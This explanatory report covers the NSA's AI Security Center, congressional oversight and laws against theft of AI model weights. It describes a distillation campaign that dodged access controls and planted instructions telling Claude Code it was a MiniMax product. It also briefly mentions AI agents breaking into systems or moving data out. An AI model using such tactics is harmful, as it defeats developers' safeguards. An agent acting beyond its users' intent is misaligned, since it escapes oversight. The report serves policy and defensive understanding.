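# The House Intelligence Committee, the NSA's AI Security Center and the protection of AI models from theft

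## The committee, the NSA center and why AI models are worth stealing

The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, or House Intelligence Committee, oversees US spy agencies for the House of Representatives. One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), collects foreign communications and helps defend the government's most sensitive computer systems. In September 2023 the NSA announced a new office, the AI Security Center, to work on securing American AI systems against foreign adversaries. Congress wrote the office into law in 2024, and the committee has since used its annual bill to propose further work for it. These efforts reflect a fairly new worry that a foreign government or company could take, for little money, an AI model that an American developer spent a great deal to make.

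### What there is to steal

AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude consist mostly of numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are close to random. During training, the computer makes a prediction, such as the next word in a text, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over trillions of words. RAND, a research organization with long ties to the US military, describes the weights in its 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* as the parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI".

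Nearly all the expense of a model comes before its weights are finished. The developer buys or rents very large numbers of chips, gathers and cleans data, pays researchers, and runs many experiments that fail. The result is a file. Anyone who copies it can run the model without repeating those steps, and can also train it further, for instance to remove the refusals its developer built in. A stolen copy is therefore worth a large share of what the original cost to train, but not all of it. The thief still needs enough chips to run the model, the copy goes out of date as the developer releases better ones, and the thief cannot learn from the weights alone how to train a successor.

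In the 2024 study, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues counted 38 ways to attack a model's weights and grouped them into nine categories, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *Picking AI's Brain*. An intruder can break into the developer's network through an unpatched flaw, through a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about, or with an employee's stolen password. An employee can steal the weights for money, out of conviction or under pressure from a foreign government. Developers also depend on other firms' software, chips and data centers, and an attacker who compromises one of these may not need to attack the developer directly. Nevo and colleagues also set out five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable state hackers. An agency like the NSA can help with that level because it watches those hackers and does similar work itself.

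The techniques and design knowledge behind a model are a separate target. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same method to this know-how and identifies 44 ways to obtain it. Weights can be kept on a few well-guarded servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and some of it can be passed on in a short conversation. The RAND researchers do not consider the problem hopeless, and write that many of the basic measures resemble what leading developers may already be doing.

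A rival can also imitate a model without breaking in. When a developer sells access to its model through a public interface, a customer can ask it millions of questions, record the answers, and train another model to imitate them. Researchers call this distillation and routinely use it for legitimate purposes, often to make a small model from a large one of their own. Distilling a rival's model produces one that behaves somewhat like it, though without the original's weights, for much less than it would cost to develop that behavior from scratch.

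### The distillation finding of September 2026

The main official account of this route is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for cyber defense. The agencies name six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these firms have extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

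Much of the companies' work went into getting and keeping access to the American models. American developers restrict access by region, so the companies went through cloud providers, aggregators that obscure who the user is, and a gray market of resellers that the agencies call "transfer stations". They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When an American firm blocked one pathway, software switched the requests to another. The companies also tested the quality of the answers to detect whether any firm had begun to tamper with them. According to the agencies, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software and planted instructions telling the tool it was a MiniMax product.

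The agencies conclude that distillation has significantly shortened the companies' development times and cut their training costs. They call the $5.6 million that DeepSeek has quoted for training its V3 model misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. According to DeepSeek's own technical report, the figure covers only the final training run and excludes the research that came before.

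Some details in the advisory are questionable. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September, and DeepSeek had already published R1 in January. Either the agencies mean later versions of the DeepSeek models or they have some dates wrong. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These problems don't undermine the broad finding, but it is narrower than the word "theft" suggests. The agencies describe breaches of terms of use that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of, which is a much weaker claim than saying it directed them. With distillation on this scale, a developer could also guard its weights perfectly and still lose much of its lead.

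### What the committee can do

The House created the committee in 1977, after investigations into abuses by the intelligence agencies. Its main tool is the Intelligence Authorization Act. Under the National Security Act, an intelligence agency may spend money only on activities that Congress has specifically authorized, and the committee writes the House version of the authorization bill each year. This power is limited because other committees decide how much money the agencies receive, and because when the authorization bill is late, the spending bills usually contain a sentence that deems the activities authorized.

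Most of the sums are in a classified annex, where the committee can also give an agency detailed directions that it does not want to publish. Members of the House can apply to read the annex under guard. Outsiders can read what the public bills require of the AI Security Center, but not how much money it gets or what else the committee has told it to do.

The committee can also order reports. Its bill for fiscal year 2027, approved in July 2026, includes several reporting requirements, according to CyberScoop's *House intel bill includes provisions on state and local threat intelligence*. One would require the Department of Energy's intelligence office to assess foreign cyberthreats to critical energy infrastructure. Agencies do not always deliver the reports they owe, so enforcement can depend on a committee member pressing for them. Representative Jason Crow, a Colorado Democrat, won an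 amendment to the same bill that would withhold part of the funding for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence until Congress receives overdue reports on the 2024 and 2026 elections.

The committee also holds hearings, most of them closed. The best-known exception is the annual hearing on worldwide threats. In closed hearings, members can question the NSA's director about stolen models in as much detail as they like, but the answers seldom reach the public, which makes the committee's oversight hard to judge from outside.

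A new task for the NSA would normally start in the chairman's draft of the authorization bill. At a session called the markup, committee members can change or add to the draft before voting on it, as the Democrats did in July 2026 with three amendments on election security. The full House may then vote on the bill, but it doesn't have to at this stage. Meanwhile, the Senate Intelligence Committee writes its own bill, which may treat the same subject differently or leave it out. Members and staff of the two committees then negotiate a common text, largely in private.

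That text usually goes into the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law on military spending and policy, because Congress passes a defense bill every year and a separate intelligence bill might never get a vote. The fiscal 2025 bill took this path, as Lottering (2024) notes in *Key Tech and Workforce Highlights in the U.S. 2025 Intel Authorization Bill*. By then the provision is about a page in an enormous package, and few members will vote against the package because of it. A provision is most likely to shrink during the private bargaining. House bills of 2025 would have ordered the NSA to write an AI Security Playbook, a set of strategies against theft, but that year's process narrowed this to a requirement for guidance.

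### Turner and Crawford

Mike Turner, an Ohio Republican, chaired the committee from January 2023 to January 2025, so the founding of the AI Security Center and the 2024 law both came during his term. In mid-January 2025, days into a new Congress, Speaker Mike Johnson removed him and gave the post to Rick Crawford, a Republican from Arkansas. The argument that followed was about Ukraine, surveillance and Turner's standing with Donald Trump, and AI played no visible part in it.

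The public record of either man's views on AI security is thin. Turner's consists mainly of the legislation his committee produced. Crawford has said a little more. When the committee approved its bill in July 2026, CyberScoop quoted him as saying it had "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race". According to the Republican summary, the bill would give the agencies much more money to use the most advanced AI models, expand the role of the AI Security Center, and improve the sharing of information about AI threats. This shows that Crawford considers AI a high priority, but it reveals little about how he thinks developers should protect their models or how far the government should require them to.

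Jim Himes of Connecticut, the committee's senior Democrat, is due to replace him as chair in January 2027, because the Democrats won the House in November 2026, as ABC News reported in *Democrats take the House* (2026). The first plan Himes has announced is an inquiry into political pressure on intelligence analysts, according to EconoTimes' *House Democrats Plan Probe Into Trump-Era Pressure on U.S. Intelligence Agencies* (2026).

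### The founding of the AI Security Center

Army General Paul Nakasone announced the center on September 28, 2023, at the National Press Club in Washington. He was then the outgoing director of the NSA and also led US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations on computer networks. Both organizations had just finished reviews of how they would use AI, which found a "clear need" to concentrate on AI security, as Matishak reported in *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*. The Associated Press, in a story that the security writer Bruce Schneier excerpts in *NSA AI Security Center*, reported that the NSA's study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge.

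Nakasone put the center inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the office that works with private companies, especially defense contractors. The choice makes sense because private companies control most AI technology. But the NSA has a formal role only in securing national security systems, the government computers that handle classified, intelligence or military information, and not the networks of commercial AI developers, which are free to reject the center's advice.

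Nakasone described AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing", and added that foreign actors must not be able to steal American AI capabilities, as Clark (2023) reported in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*. That definition covers two jobs. The first is to help the military, the spy agencies and their contractors adopt AI safely, through best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks. The second is to help AI companies understand who is after their intellectual property and work with them to stop it. MeriTalk quotes Nakasone giving the center this second job in the same speech. Clark's article, which the Defense Department's news service produced, leads with the first job. Nakasone's successor, General Timothy Haugh, still named both a year later, in remarks that appear in the Department of War's *AI Security Center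 Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*.

Nakasone named American industry, the national laboratories, universities, the rest of the intelligence community, the Defense Department and selected foreign governments as partners for the center. He did not say who would lead it or how large it might grow.

In the autumn of 2026 the NSA began to replace its directorates with five "mission centers", one of them for AI. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, found it unclear what would become of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. On September 29 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The NSA now calls the AI Security Center the Super Intelligence Security Center. The order does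 not change existing legal definitions for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*.

### What the center has published

The center has published few documents under its own name. In July 2026 the NSA's press page listed three items under the center's tag, one of which announced the agency's attendance at a trade conference. A fuller list has to include guidance that the NSA issued as an agency, which the center may or may not have contributed to.

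| Date | Publication | NSA body named | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | The center | Users |
| May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | The center | Users and developers |
| December 2025 | *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* | NSA | Users |
| March 2026 | Guidance on the AI supply chain | NSA | Mostly users |
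| April 2026 | *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | NSA | Users |
| September 2026 | Advisory on Chinese distillation | NSA | Developers |
| October 2026 | *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* | The center, under its new name | Developers and testers |

Most of this is advice to users. The center's first document is for government offices and defense contractors that run AI systems "designed and developed by an external entity" (NSA, 2024). An organization that runs a model on its own servers holds a copy of the weights, which could be stolen, so the document also recommends isolating the place where they are stored. The December 2025 principles, which the NSA issued with partners including CISA and Australia's cyber security agency, concern AI in the systems that control industrial equipment. The supply-chain guidance covers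 risks from other firms' data, models, software and hardware, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. The April 2026 paper, which Australia led and the NSA (2026) joined, is for organizations adopting AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

Developers have received less guidance, and most of it came late. The NSA did have an earlier text for them to build on, *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which Risk and Resilience Hub lists among the releases that preceded the center's first. The 2025 paper on data security partly concerns developers, because it covers data used for training as well as for operation (NSA, 2025). The distillation advisory, which came three years after Nakasone's speech, is the first document on the list written specifically for companies with a model to protect. NSA, CISA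 and FBI use it to urge American developers to look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, such as a new account that immediately runs at its maximum. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is worth less, and sharing information with other developers and cloud providers, since each sees only part of a campaign.

The October 2026 guidance is for developers too, but it mainly addresses AI agents that act outside their users' intent, rather than foreign theft. It offers ten practices for such incidents, for example when an agent breaks into a system or moves sensitive data out of one (NSA, 2026). The center issued it with CISA and CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models.

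None of these public documents is a full guide to protecting a leading developer's weights from a foreign intelligence service, which is roughly what the AI Security Playbook was supposed to be. The center may well tell companies more in private. States have moved toward binding rules. From January 1, 2027, an Illinois law will require large developers to adopt safeguards against the theft of model weights, as Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

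## The 2024 law that put the center into statute

For almost fifteen months, the AI Security Center existed only on the NSA director's authority, and no law stopped a later director from closing it. That changed on December 23, 2024, when President Joe Biden signed the annual defense bill, which included the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025. Section 6504 of that act concerns the center. The provision came from the Senate. The House Intelligence Committee's bill that year had no section on the center or on securing AI.

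### What section 6504 requires

Section 6504(b) of the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) gave the director of the NSA 90 days to establish an AI Security Center inside the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The March 2025 deadline mattered little because Nakasone had already put the center there in 2023. In effect, the section required the director to keep an existing office, although the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote in *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* that the section "creates" the center.

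Congress made the AI Security Center harder to move by specifying in the 2024 law that it sits within the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. If the NSA's 2026 reorganization eliminates the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the law will no longer match the agency's structure, and Congress may have to amend it.

Subsection (c) directs the center to develop guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence" techniques and to promote secure ways of adopting AI in the defense industry and among managers of national security systems. The center must also perform "such other functions as the Director considers appropriate".

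Subsection (a) defines counter-artificial intelligence as methods of extracting information about an AI system's behavior or characteristics, or of learning how to manipulate the system. The aim must be to undermine the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of that system or an adjacent one, which means learning its secrets, making its results unreliable or stopping it from working. For example, someone who tests an image-recognition system until he finds a paint pattern that hides a truck from it is using a counter-AI technique.

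These functions ask very little of the center. Congress set no deadline for the guidance, did not specify who should receive it, and did not require the center to publish it or keep it up to date. The center's April 2024 document on deploying AI systems, which came out eight months before the law, arguably satisfied the first two functions already. The section also contains no minimum budget or staff. (In December 2025 Congress amended it to require a specific product.)

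The firmest limit on the director is in the original subsection (d), which bars closing the center until December 23, 2027, three years after enactment. At least six months before closing it, the director must send the House and Senate intelligence committees a report explaining the decision, including "resource trades, effectiveness, priority". The subsection sets no end date, so the center continues unless a director closes it. A closure does not need the committees' approval, though six months' notice might give them time to forbid it in the next authorization bill.

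This section of the law protects the center's existence better than its work, because it would not require a director who cut the center to a handful of people to report that to the committees.

### How the text reached the defense bill

The wording comes from a bill that Mark Warner (D-Va.), then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced with Thom Tillis (R-N.C.) on May 1, 2024. Most of the bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, dealt with tracking flaws and incidents in AI systems, but section 5 would have established the center. Senator Mark Warner's office (2024) published an endorsement from IBM, which also urged Congress to fund the work adequately.

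The Senate sent that bill to its Commerce Committee. Three weeks later Warner's own committee voted 17 to 0 to approve S. 4443, its intelligence bill for the year, according to the committee's report, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024). Section 505 repeated the text on the center almost word for word. In July Warner and Marco Rubio, the committee's vice chairman, offered the intelligence bill as an amendment to the Senate's defense bill (Congressional Record, 2024), so the provision no longer depended on the Commerce Committee.

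AGORA, a public database of AI laws and proposals, has the full text of section 505 in its entry *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024). Section 505 would have given the center more to do than the law did, but less protection from closure.

| | Senate bill, section 505 | Law, section 6504 |
|---|---|---|
| Place and deadline | Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, 90 days | Same |
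| Guidance against counter-AI techniques | Yes | Yes |
| Secure adoption in national security systems and the defense industry | Yes | Yes |
| Other functions the director chooses | Yes | Yes |
| Research test bed | Yes | No |
| Researchers' access to proprietary models | Yes, if the vendor agrees | No |
| Coordination with NIST's AI Safety Institute | Yes | No |
| Rules for closing the center | None | Three-year minimum and a report |

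### The test bed that Congress dropped

The test bed, the most ambitious part of the Senate's plan, would have let companies and universities study the security of AI systems in a secure NSA facility at a subsidized price. It could have included proprietary models, whose weights developers keep private. Outside researchers can normally use such models only through the public interface, so they can't examine the weights for hidden flaws or test how an attacker might use stolen weights.

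Developers would have taken part voluntarily. The NSA could offer them incentives, for instance through contracts, but could not require them to provide a model. It could restrict what the researchers published only as needed to protect classified information or the developers' secrets. Other federal agencies could also use the test bed if they covered the cost.

This plan would have helped protect models by giving the NSA regular working contact with the companies whose models foreign governments want to steal, which guidance documents alone do not provide. But each model a developer placed in the test bed would have added another copy of the weights to guard. The NSA is probably better at guarding secrets than most companies, though it has had serious leaks.

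Section 505 would also have required the center to coordinate with the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. That institute, which the department renamed CAISI in 2025, was already building relationships with developers and testing their models. The law lets the NSA decide whether to work with the institute. The two have worked together, for example on the October 2026 guidance, so losing this clause seems to have mattered less than losing the test bed.

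The public record does not explain why the negotiators made these cuts. The most likely place for a reason is the explanatory statement that Turner submitted for both committees on December 17, 2024, but it does not mention the center (Congressional Record, 2024). The statement does include some other material that the negotiators left out of the law. For example, the Senate bill had sections ordering studies of foreign-owned farmland and of countries that sell citizenship to investors, and in the statement the committees direct the agencies to carry out both. The negotiators could easily have kept a version of the test bed in the same way, such as a study of its cost, but they did not do so publicly. The statement refers to a classified annex for details of the committees' decisions, and that annex may contain something about the cuts.

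One plausible reason is the November 2024 election. Section 505 told the NSA to rely as far as practicable on computing and other resources from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump had campaigned on repealing and revoked on his first day in office. Negotiators in December 2024 could see that the test bed might soon lose those resources, and that the institute named in the bill, which the Biden administration had created, had an uncertain future. No public document establishes the reason, however, and it may equally be that negotiators objected to the cost or that the NSA did not want the job.

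The NSA could still build a test bed under the law, since the director can add functions. Warner tried again in July 2026, introducing the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), which would add a test bed to section 6504 and drop the voluntary approach. Developers of the most capable models would have to give the center access to each one, including its weights, at least 21 days before release or face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The drafting is rough in places. The fine depends partly on whether the developer has obtained security guidance that the bill calls voluntary, and the test bed would still draw on Biden's revoked order.

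### Threat briefings for AI vendors

Section 504 of S. 4443 also failed to become law. It would have given the president 180 days to set up procedures for AI vendors, computing providers and researchers to alert the government to dangers, including signs that someone had broken into an AI system. Under the bill, agencies "may provide" vendors with briefings on foreign attempts to exploit their systems, although the summary in AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 504* (2024) describes the briefings as mandatory. Even with optional briefings, section 504 came closer to protecting private developers than anything in section 6504.

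### Turner's bill

Turner introduced the House committee's bill, H.R. 8512, the same day the Senate committee approved its own. At the markup on June 11, 2024, he offered a full replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8512* (2024), and the committee adopted it by voice vote. AI does not appear in any of the text's section titles. The part on technology and innovation has five sections, on secure rooms for handling intelligence, research grants, biotechnology, and delays in security clearances and polygraph tests. The section on grants comes closest to addressing the theft of technology. It would have required a study of how to keep the spy agencies' research money from benefiting hostile countries.

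The committee's report on the bill, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), contains several pages of directions to the agencies. These mention AI as a tool, in a requirement that the Energy Department brief the committees on screening foreign visitors to the national laboratories, including whether AI could help. When the committee approved the bill, Turner and Himes (2024) spoke of China's and Russia's nuclear programs and space weapons.

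They had taken a similar line on the previous year's act. In their statement, which Vote Smart reproduces in *With Increased Terror Threat, We Need This Year's Intelligence Authorization Act*, they praised the act's support for the "expanded adoption of advanced technology" by the spy agencies, which is a different goal from protecting AI companies from spies.

Deborah Ross of North Carolina and Don Beyer of Virginia introduced a House version of Warner's first bill, according to *Ross, Beyer Introduce Legislation to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Security, Mitigate Risk Incidents*, an announcement from Ross's office. Both are Democrats, and neither sat on Turner's committee.

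Turner's role in section 6504 was therefore to agree to it. He and his staff negotiated the final act with the Senate committee, and when the House passed it on December 11, he and Himes welcomed it in *Turner and Himes Praise Bipartisan Intelligence Authorization Act* (2024). The Senate passed it a week later. The rules for closing the center are in neither committee's bill, so negotiators must have added them, but the record does not show who proposed them.

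### Theft from private developers

In 2023, Nakasone gave the center the job of helping AI companies protect their intellectual property, but Section 6504 does not clearly include it. The listed functions do not mention model weights, trade secrets or commercial AI developers. A developer that sells to the Pentagon may count as part of the defense industry, but the function covering that industry is about adopting AI securely, which a company can do while guarding its own models badly.

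Whether guidance against counter-AI techniques covers theft depends on how one reads the definition. An intruder who copies a file of weights with an employee's stolen password has used an ordinary hacking technique, but a lawyer could argue that the weights are "characteristics" of the system and that copying them destroys its confidentiality. Distillation fits the first half of the definition well, because the distiller questions a model to learn its behavior. It fits the second half less well, because the distiller mainly wants a cheap competing product and the developer was already selling the answers.

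The clause on other functions allows the center to work on theft, so in practice the director does not need to win this argument. But the clause does not require the center to do that work, and the section places no obligation on developers.

Congress was more explicit about other industries. Section 6509 of the same act, which came from Turner's bill, ordered the director of national intelligence to write a strategy for sharing threat information with Americans who work abroad on energy and critical mineral projects. The strategy, which had no equivalent for AI developers, had to cover economic espionage and threats to trade secrets.

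A separate section of the defense bill, section 225, addressed the theft of AI models. As the Center for AI Policy points out, it required a Defense Department council to identify models that would be dangerous if an adversary obtained them and to develop strategies against "unauthorized access" to them. Congress thus gave that council the task closest to preventing theft, and gave the NSA's center a general duty to write guidance.

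## The 2025 playbook proposal and the narrower guidance that became law

Six months after the 2024 law, four House members proposed giving the AI Security Center the job that law had left unclear. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), or H.R. 3919, would have ordered the NSA's director, acting through the center, to write an "AI Security Playbook" of strategies for protecting advanced AI from theft. Darin LaHood (R-Ill.) introduced the bill on June 11, 2025, with John Moolenaar (R-Mich.), Raja Krishnamoorthi (D-Ill.) and Josh Gottheimer (D-N.J.). Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi led the House select committee on China. Krishnamoorthi and Gottheimer also sat on the House Intelligence Committee, which received the bill.

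The sponsors justified the bill mainly by citing competition with China. Moolenaar called AI "a strategic asset", and LaHood accused the Chinese Communist Party of "aggressively targeting" American AI, MeriTalk reported. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill as a "first step toward hardening lab security", according to MacKenzie's *New Bill Would Create “AI Security Playbook”*. The group cited research by Gladstone AI, which found that fairly cheap attacks could put a leading developer out of action for months and that spies could steal its model weights, though the bill dealt only with theft.

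The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* adds that the greatest danger is the theft of unreleased models. Rivals can't query these models to distill them, so they would have to break in or recruit an insider.

### What section 411 would have required

Rick Crawford put the proposal into his authorization bill for fiscal year 2026, H.R. 5167, as section 411. His committee, the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, approved the bill by unanimous consent on September 10, 2025, according to its report, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Crawford's text gave the NSA 180 days and one year after enactment to submit the two reports to Congress, up from 90 and 270 days in LaHood's. It also listed agencies for the director to consult as appropriate, including CAISI, but otherwise changed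 little.

The playbook would have applied to "covered AI technologies", meaning advanced AI that the NSA's director judged would pose "a grave national security threat" if stolen. Examples included systems that match or exceed human experts in chemical, biological and nuclear matters, in hacking, in persuasion or in improving themselves.

The proposal defined "technology theft" broadly, as the unauthorized taking or copying of such a system or of components such as its weights, architecture or core algorithmic insights. The listed methods were cyberattacks, insiders, side-channel attacks (which infer secrets from physical traces such as a chip's power use) and "exploitation of public interfaces", which seems to describe distillation. The thief could be a government or any other actor with enough resources, so the NSA would not have had to show that a foreign government was behind a company's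 campaign.

Section 411 required five things of the playbook:

1. Identify weak points at AI data centers and developers, especially risks that ordinary computer systems don't face.
2. Identify the components and knowledge that would most help a thief develop comparable AI.
3. Set out strategies for detecting, preventing and responding to attacks.
4. Identify the levels of security, if any, that would need substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing the most advanced AI.
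5. Analyze how the government would be involved.

The fifth part was to describe a hypothetical project to build such AI in "a highly secure governmental environment". The NSA would have had to consider how to vet and clear the staff, control access to the network, protect the weights and keep out spies. Section 411 would have made the NSA explain to Congress what moving AI development into a government facility might involve, but it did not authorize the project.

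Under a separate clause, the fourth part did not authorize or require any regulation or enforcement. The rest of section 411 gave the NSA no power over companies either. It required the director to engage with prominent developers, including by reviewing their security documents, interviewing experts, holding roundtables and visiting facilities, but a developer could have refused a visit. The director also had to work with a federally funded research center that had studied how to protect models from state hackers, a description that fits RAND. The final report had to include a public version.

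### RAND's levels of security

Section 411 did not define its "levels of security", but the idea probably comes from RAND's 2024 study of model weights, in which Nevo and colleagues rank security by the attackers it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional hackers who spend limited effort on any one target. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and level 5 should withstand their governments' top-priority operations. RAND noted when it announced the study that the possible attacks it lists range from simple trickery to a military takeover.

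The upper levels help explain why the playbook proposal addressed government involvement. A company can buy better software and hire more guards, but it cannot grant security clearances or find out for itself what a foreign intelligence service is planning. The 2024 study described level 5 as out of reach for developers at the time and predicted that they would need help from national security agencies. Its information about the industry is more than two years old, so it can't show how well developers protect their weights today, but the levels are still useful for specifying which attackers a defense should stop.

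In its 2026 report on know-how, RAND estimates that better algorithms roughly triple effective computing power each year, so an adversary that stole them could save years of work. Section 411 already covered this kind of theft.

### The Senate version

Todd Young (R-Ind.) and Mark Kelly (D-Ariz.), both members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced a companion bill in November 2025. FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* describes the bill's product as a playbook, but the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) uses the word "guidance". Young and Kelly also left out the House bill's levels of security, government-run site and clause disclaiming regulation.

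The senators extended the guidance to cover sabotage and the AI supply chain, which includes models, data and the computers that run them. The NSA would also have had to prepare classified material for briefing service providers. The senators kept the required talks with developers and both reports to Congress. In a press release quoted by FedScoop, Kelly said that much of the economy and the military now relies on AI, so weaknesses in AI leave the country vulnerable.

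### What became law

On December 18, 2025, Trump signed the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (Public Law 119-60), which included the intelligence act. Section 6601 amends section 6504, the 2024 provision on the AI Security Center, to make developing guidance against "technology theft by nation-state adversaries" one of the center's functions, but it contains no playbook.

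| | House bill, section 411 | Young–Kelly bill | Law, section 6601 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | States and other well-resourced actors | Same, if foreign | Nation-state adversaries |
| Theft or sabotage | Theft | Both | Both |
| Supply chain | Not named | Named | Named |
| Model weights | Named | Named | Not named |
| Study of a government-run site | Yes | No | No |
| Consultation with developers | Required | Required | Optional |
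| Deadline | Final report within one year | Same | None |
| Reports to Congress | Two | Two | None |
| Publication | Public version required | Public version required | Required, but may be classified |

The law improves on the 2024 text. Theft is now among the center's listed functions, so the director no longer needs the clause on "other functions" to justify work on the problem. The guidance must identify vulnerabilities, the parts of the supply chain and development process that would help an adversary, and strategies for handling attacks. Much of this wording resembles Young and Kelly's.

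But the director decides when to finish the guidance and whom to consult. The director "shall publish" it, but can do so at a classified level and share it only with the agencies, researchers and companies that the director considers appropriate. The director might satisfy the law with a document that only a few cleared employees at AI companies could read. The director may also offer computing resources to outside partners, a provision that slightly resembles the test bed that Congress dropped in 2024.

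The change in which attackers are covered could matter for distillation. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the agencies behind the September 2026 advisory call the Chinese companies' tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". However, the agencies do not say that the Chinese government directed the campaigns, and section 6601 doesn't define technology theft. A lawyer could reasonably doubt that a private company breaking a developer's terms of use amounts to theft by a nation-state. Section 411's definitions would have largely avoided that argument.

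Congress set no deadline for the NSA's AI guidance, but it was stricter elsewhere in the same act. Section 6612, on biological threats, gave the director of national intelligence 90 days to produce a plan for sharing intelligence and required three annual progress reports.

### Why the proposal shrank

The committees have not publicly explained the change. The Senate and House Intelligence Committees' *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* discusses the neighboring section 6602 but does not mention section 6601. The statement also requires agencies to follow all directions in the two committees' earlier reports. The House report describes section 411 but does not direct agencies to carry it out, and the directions it does give concern other matters, such as Iranian oil sales.

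Disagreement between the two chambers could explain why the negotiators dropped the government-run site, since Young and Kelly had not asked for one. It explains the other cuts less well, because their bill and Crawford's both required talks with developers and two reports, and the negotiators removed those too. They may have wanted less paperwork, since the same act also modifies and repeals other reporting requirements. The NSA may also have resisted fixed dates, but no public document shows the reason for the cuts.

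The negotiators could have kept the reports without putting them in the law. They did this with another House provision, on foreign travel by Energy Department staff, which they turned into a direction in the joint statement. They may have given the NSA similar directions about AI in the classified annex.

### The companion provisions

Three other sections of the law concern the intelligence agencies' use of AI. Section 6604 gave the director of national intelligence 60 days to develop standards requiring agencies and their contractors to remove the DeepSeek application from national security systems, with exceptions for research and national security purposes. Crawford's bill had also named High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, but the final section covers only the application and its successors. A separate ban for the Defense Department, in section 1532, names High Flyer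 and extends to AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). These bans keep American secrets away from Chinese software but don't stop Chinese companies from copying American models.

Section 6602 requires intelligence agencies to adopt policies for sharing custom-built AI components, including model weights, with other agencies that rely on similar systems, as far as protecting their sources and methods allows. Sharing could save the agencies money but, like the test bed, it would create more copies that need guarding. Section 6603 requires standards for testing AI models and applies the agencies' AI policies to publicly available models that they run on classified systems.

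Crawford also backed a larger proposal that might have helped AI developers. H.R. 5167 would have turned the existing counterintelligence center, under the director of national intelligence, into a National Counterintelligence Center with authority to direct other agencies' work against foreign spies. The new center would also have set up a way for companies and the government to share information about suspected threats. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wanted to move the existing center to the FBI instead, according to its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The intelligence division of the enacted law contains neither plan.

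### What the NSA has issued since

As of early December 2026, the NSA does not appear to have announced any document as the guidance that section 6601 requires. Several of its publications overlap with the section. According to CADE, the supply-chain guidance of March 2026 warns of attacks that extract data from a model. The September advisory covers distillation. The NSA did not mention section 6601 when it announced the October guidance on AI incidents.

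The NSA could argue that its public documents together meet the requirement, although they are not a full guide to protecting weights. It may also have shared classified guidance with selected companies. The NSA's web page for the center, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, includes theft in its definition of AI security. It describes the center's purpose as promoting secure AI in national security systems and the defense industry, without mentioning commercial developers.

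### Is voluntary guidance enough?

One objection to section 6601 is that it binds no company. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat the security of leading AI developers as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". A company that pays for very strong security bears the whole cost, while the country shares the harm if an adversary steals the model. The company also risks falling behind rivals that spend less on security. Guidance on how to protect models can't remove either problem.

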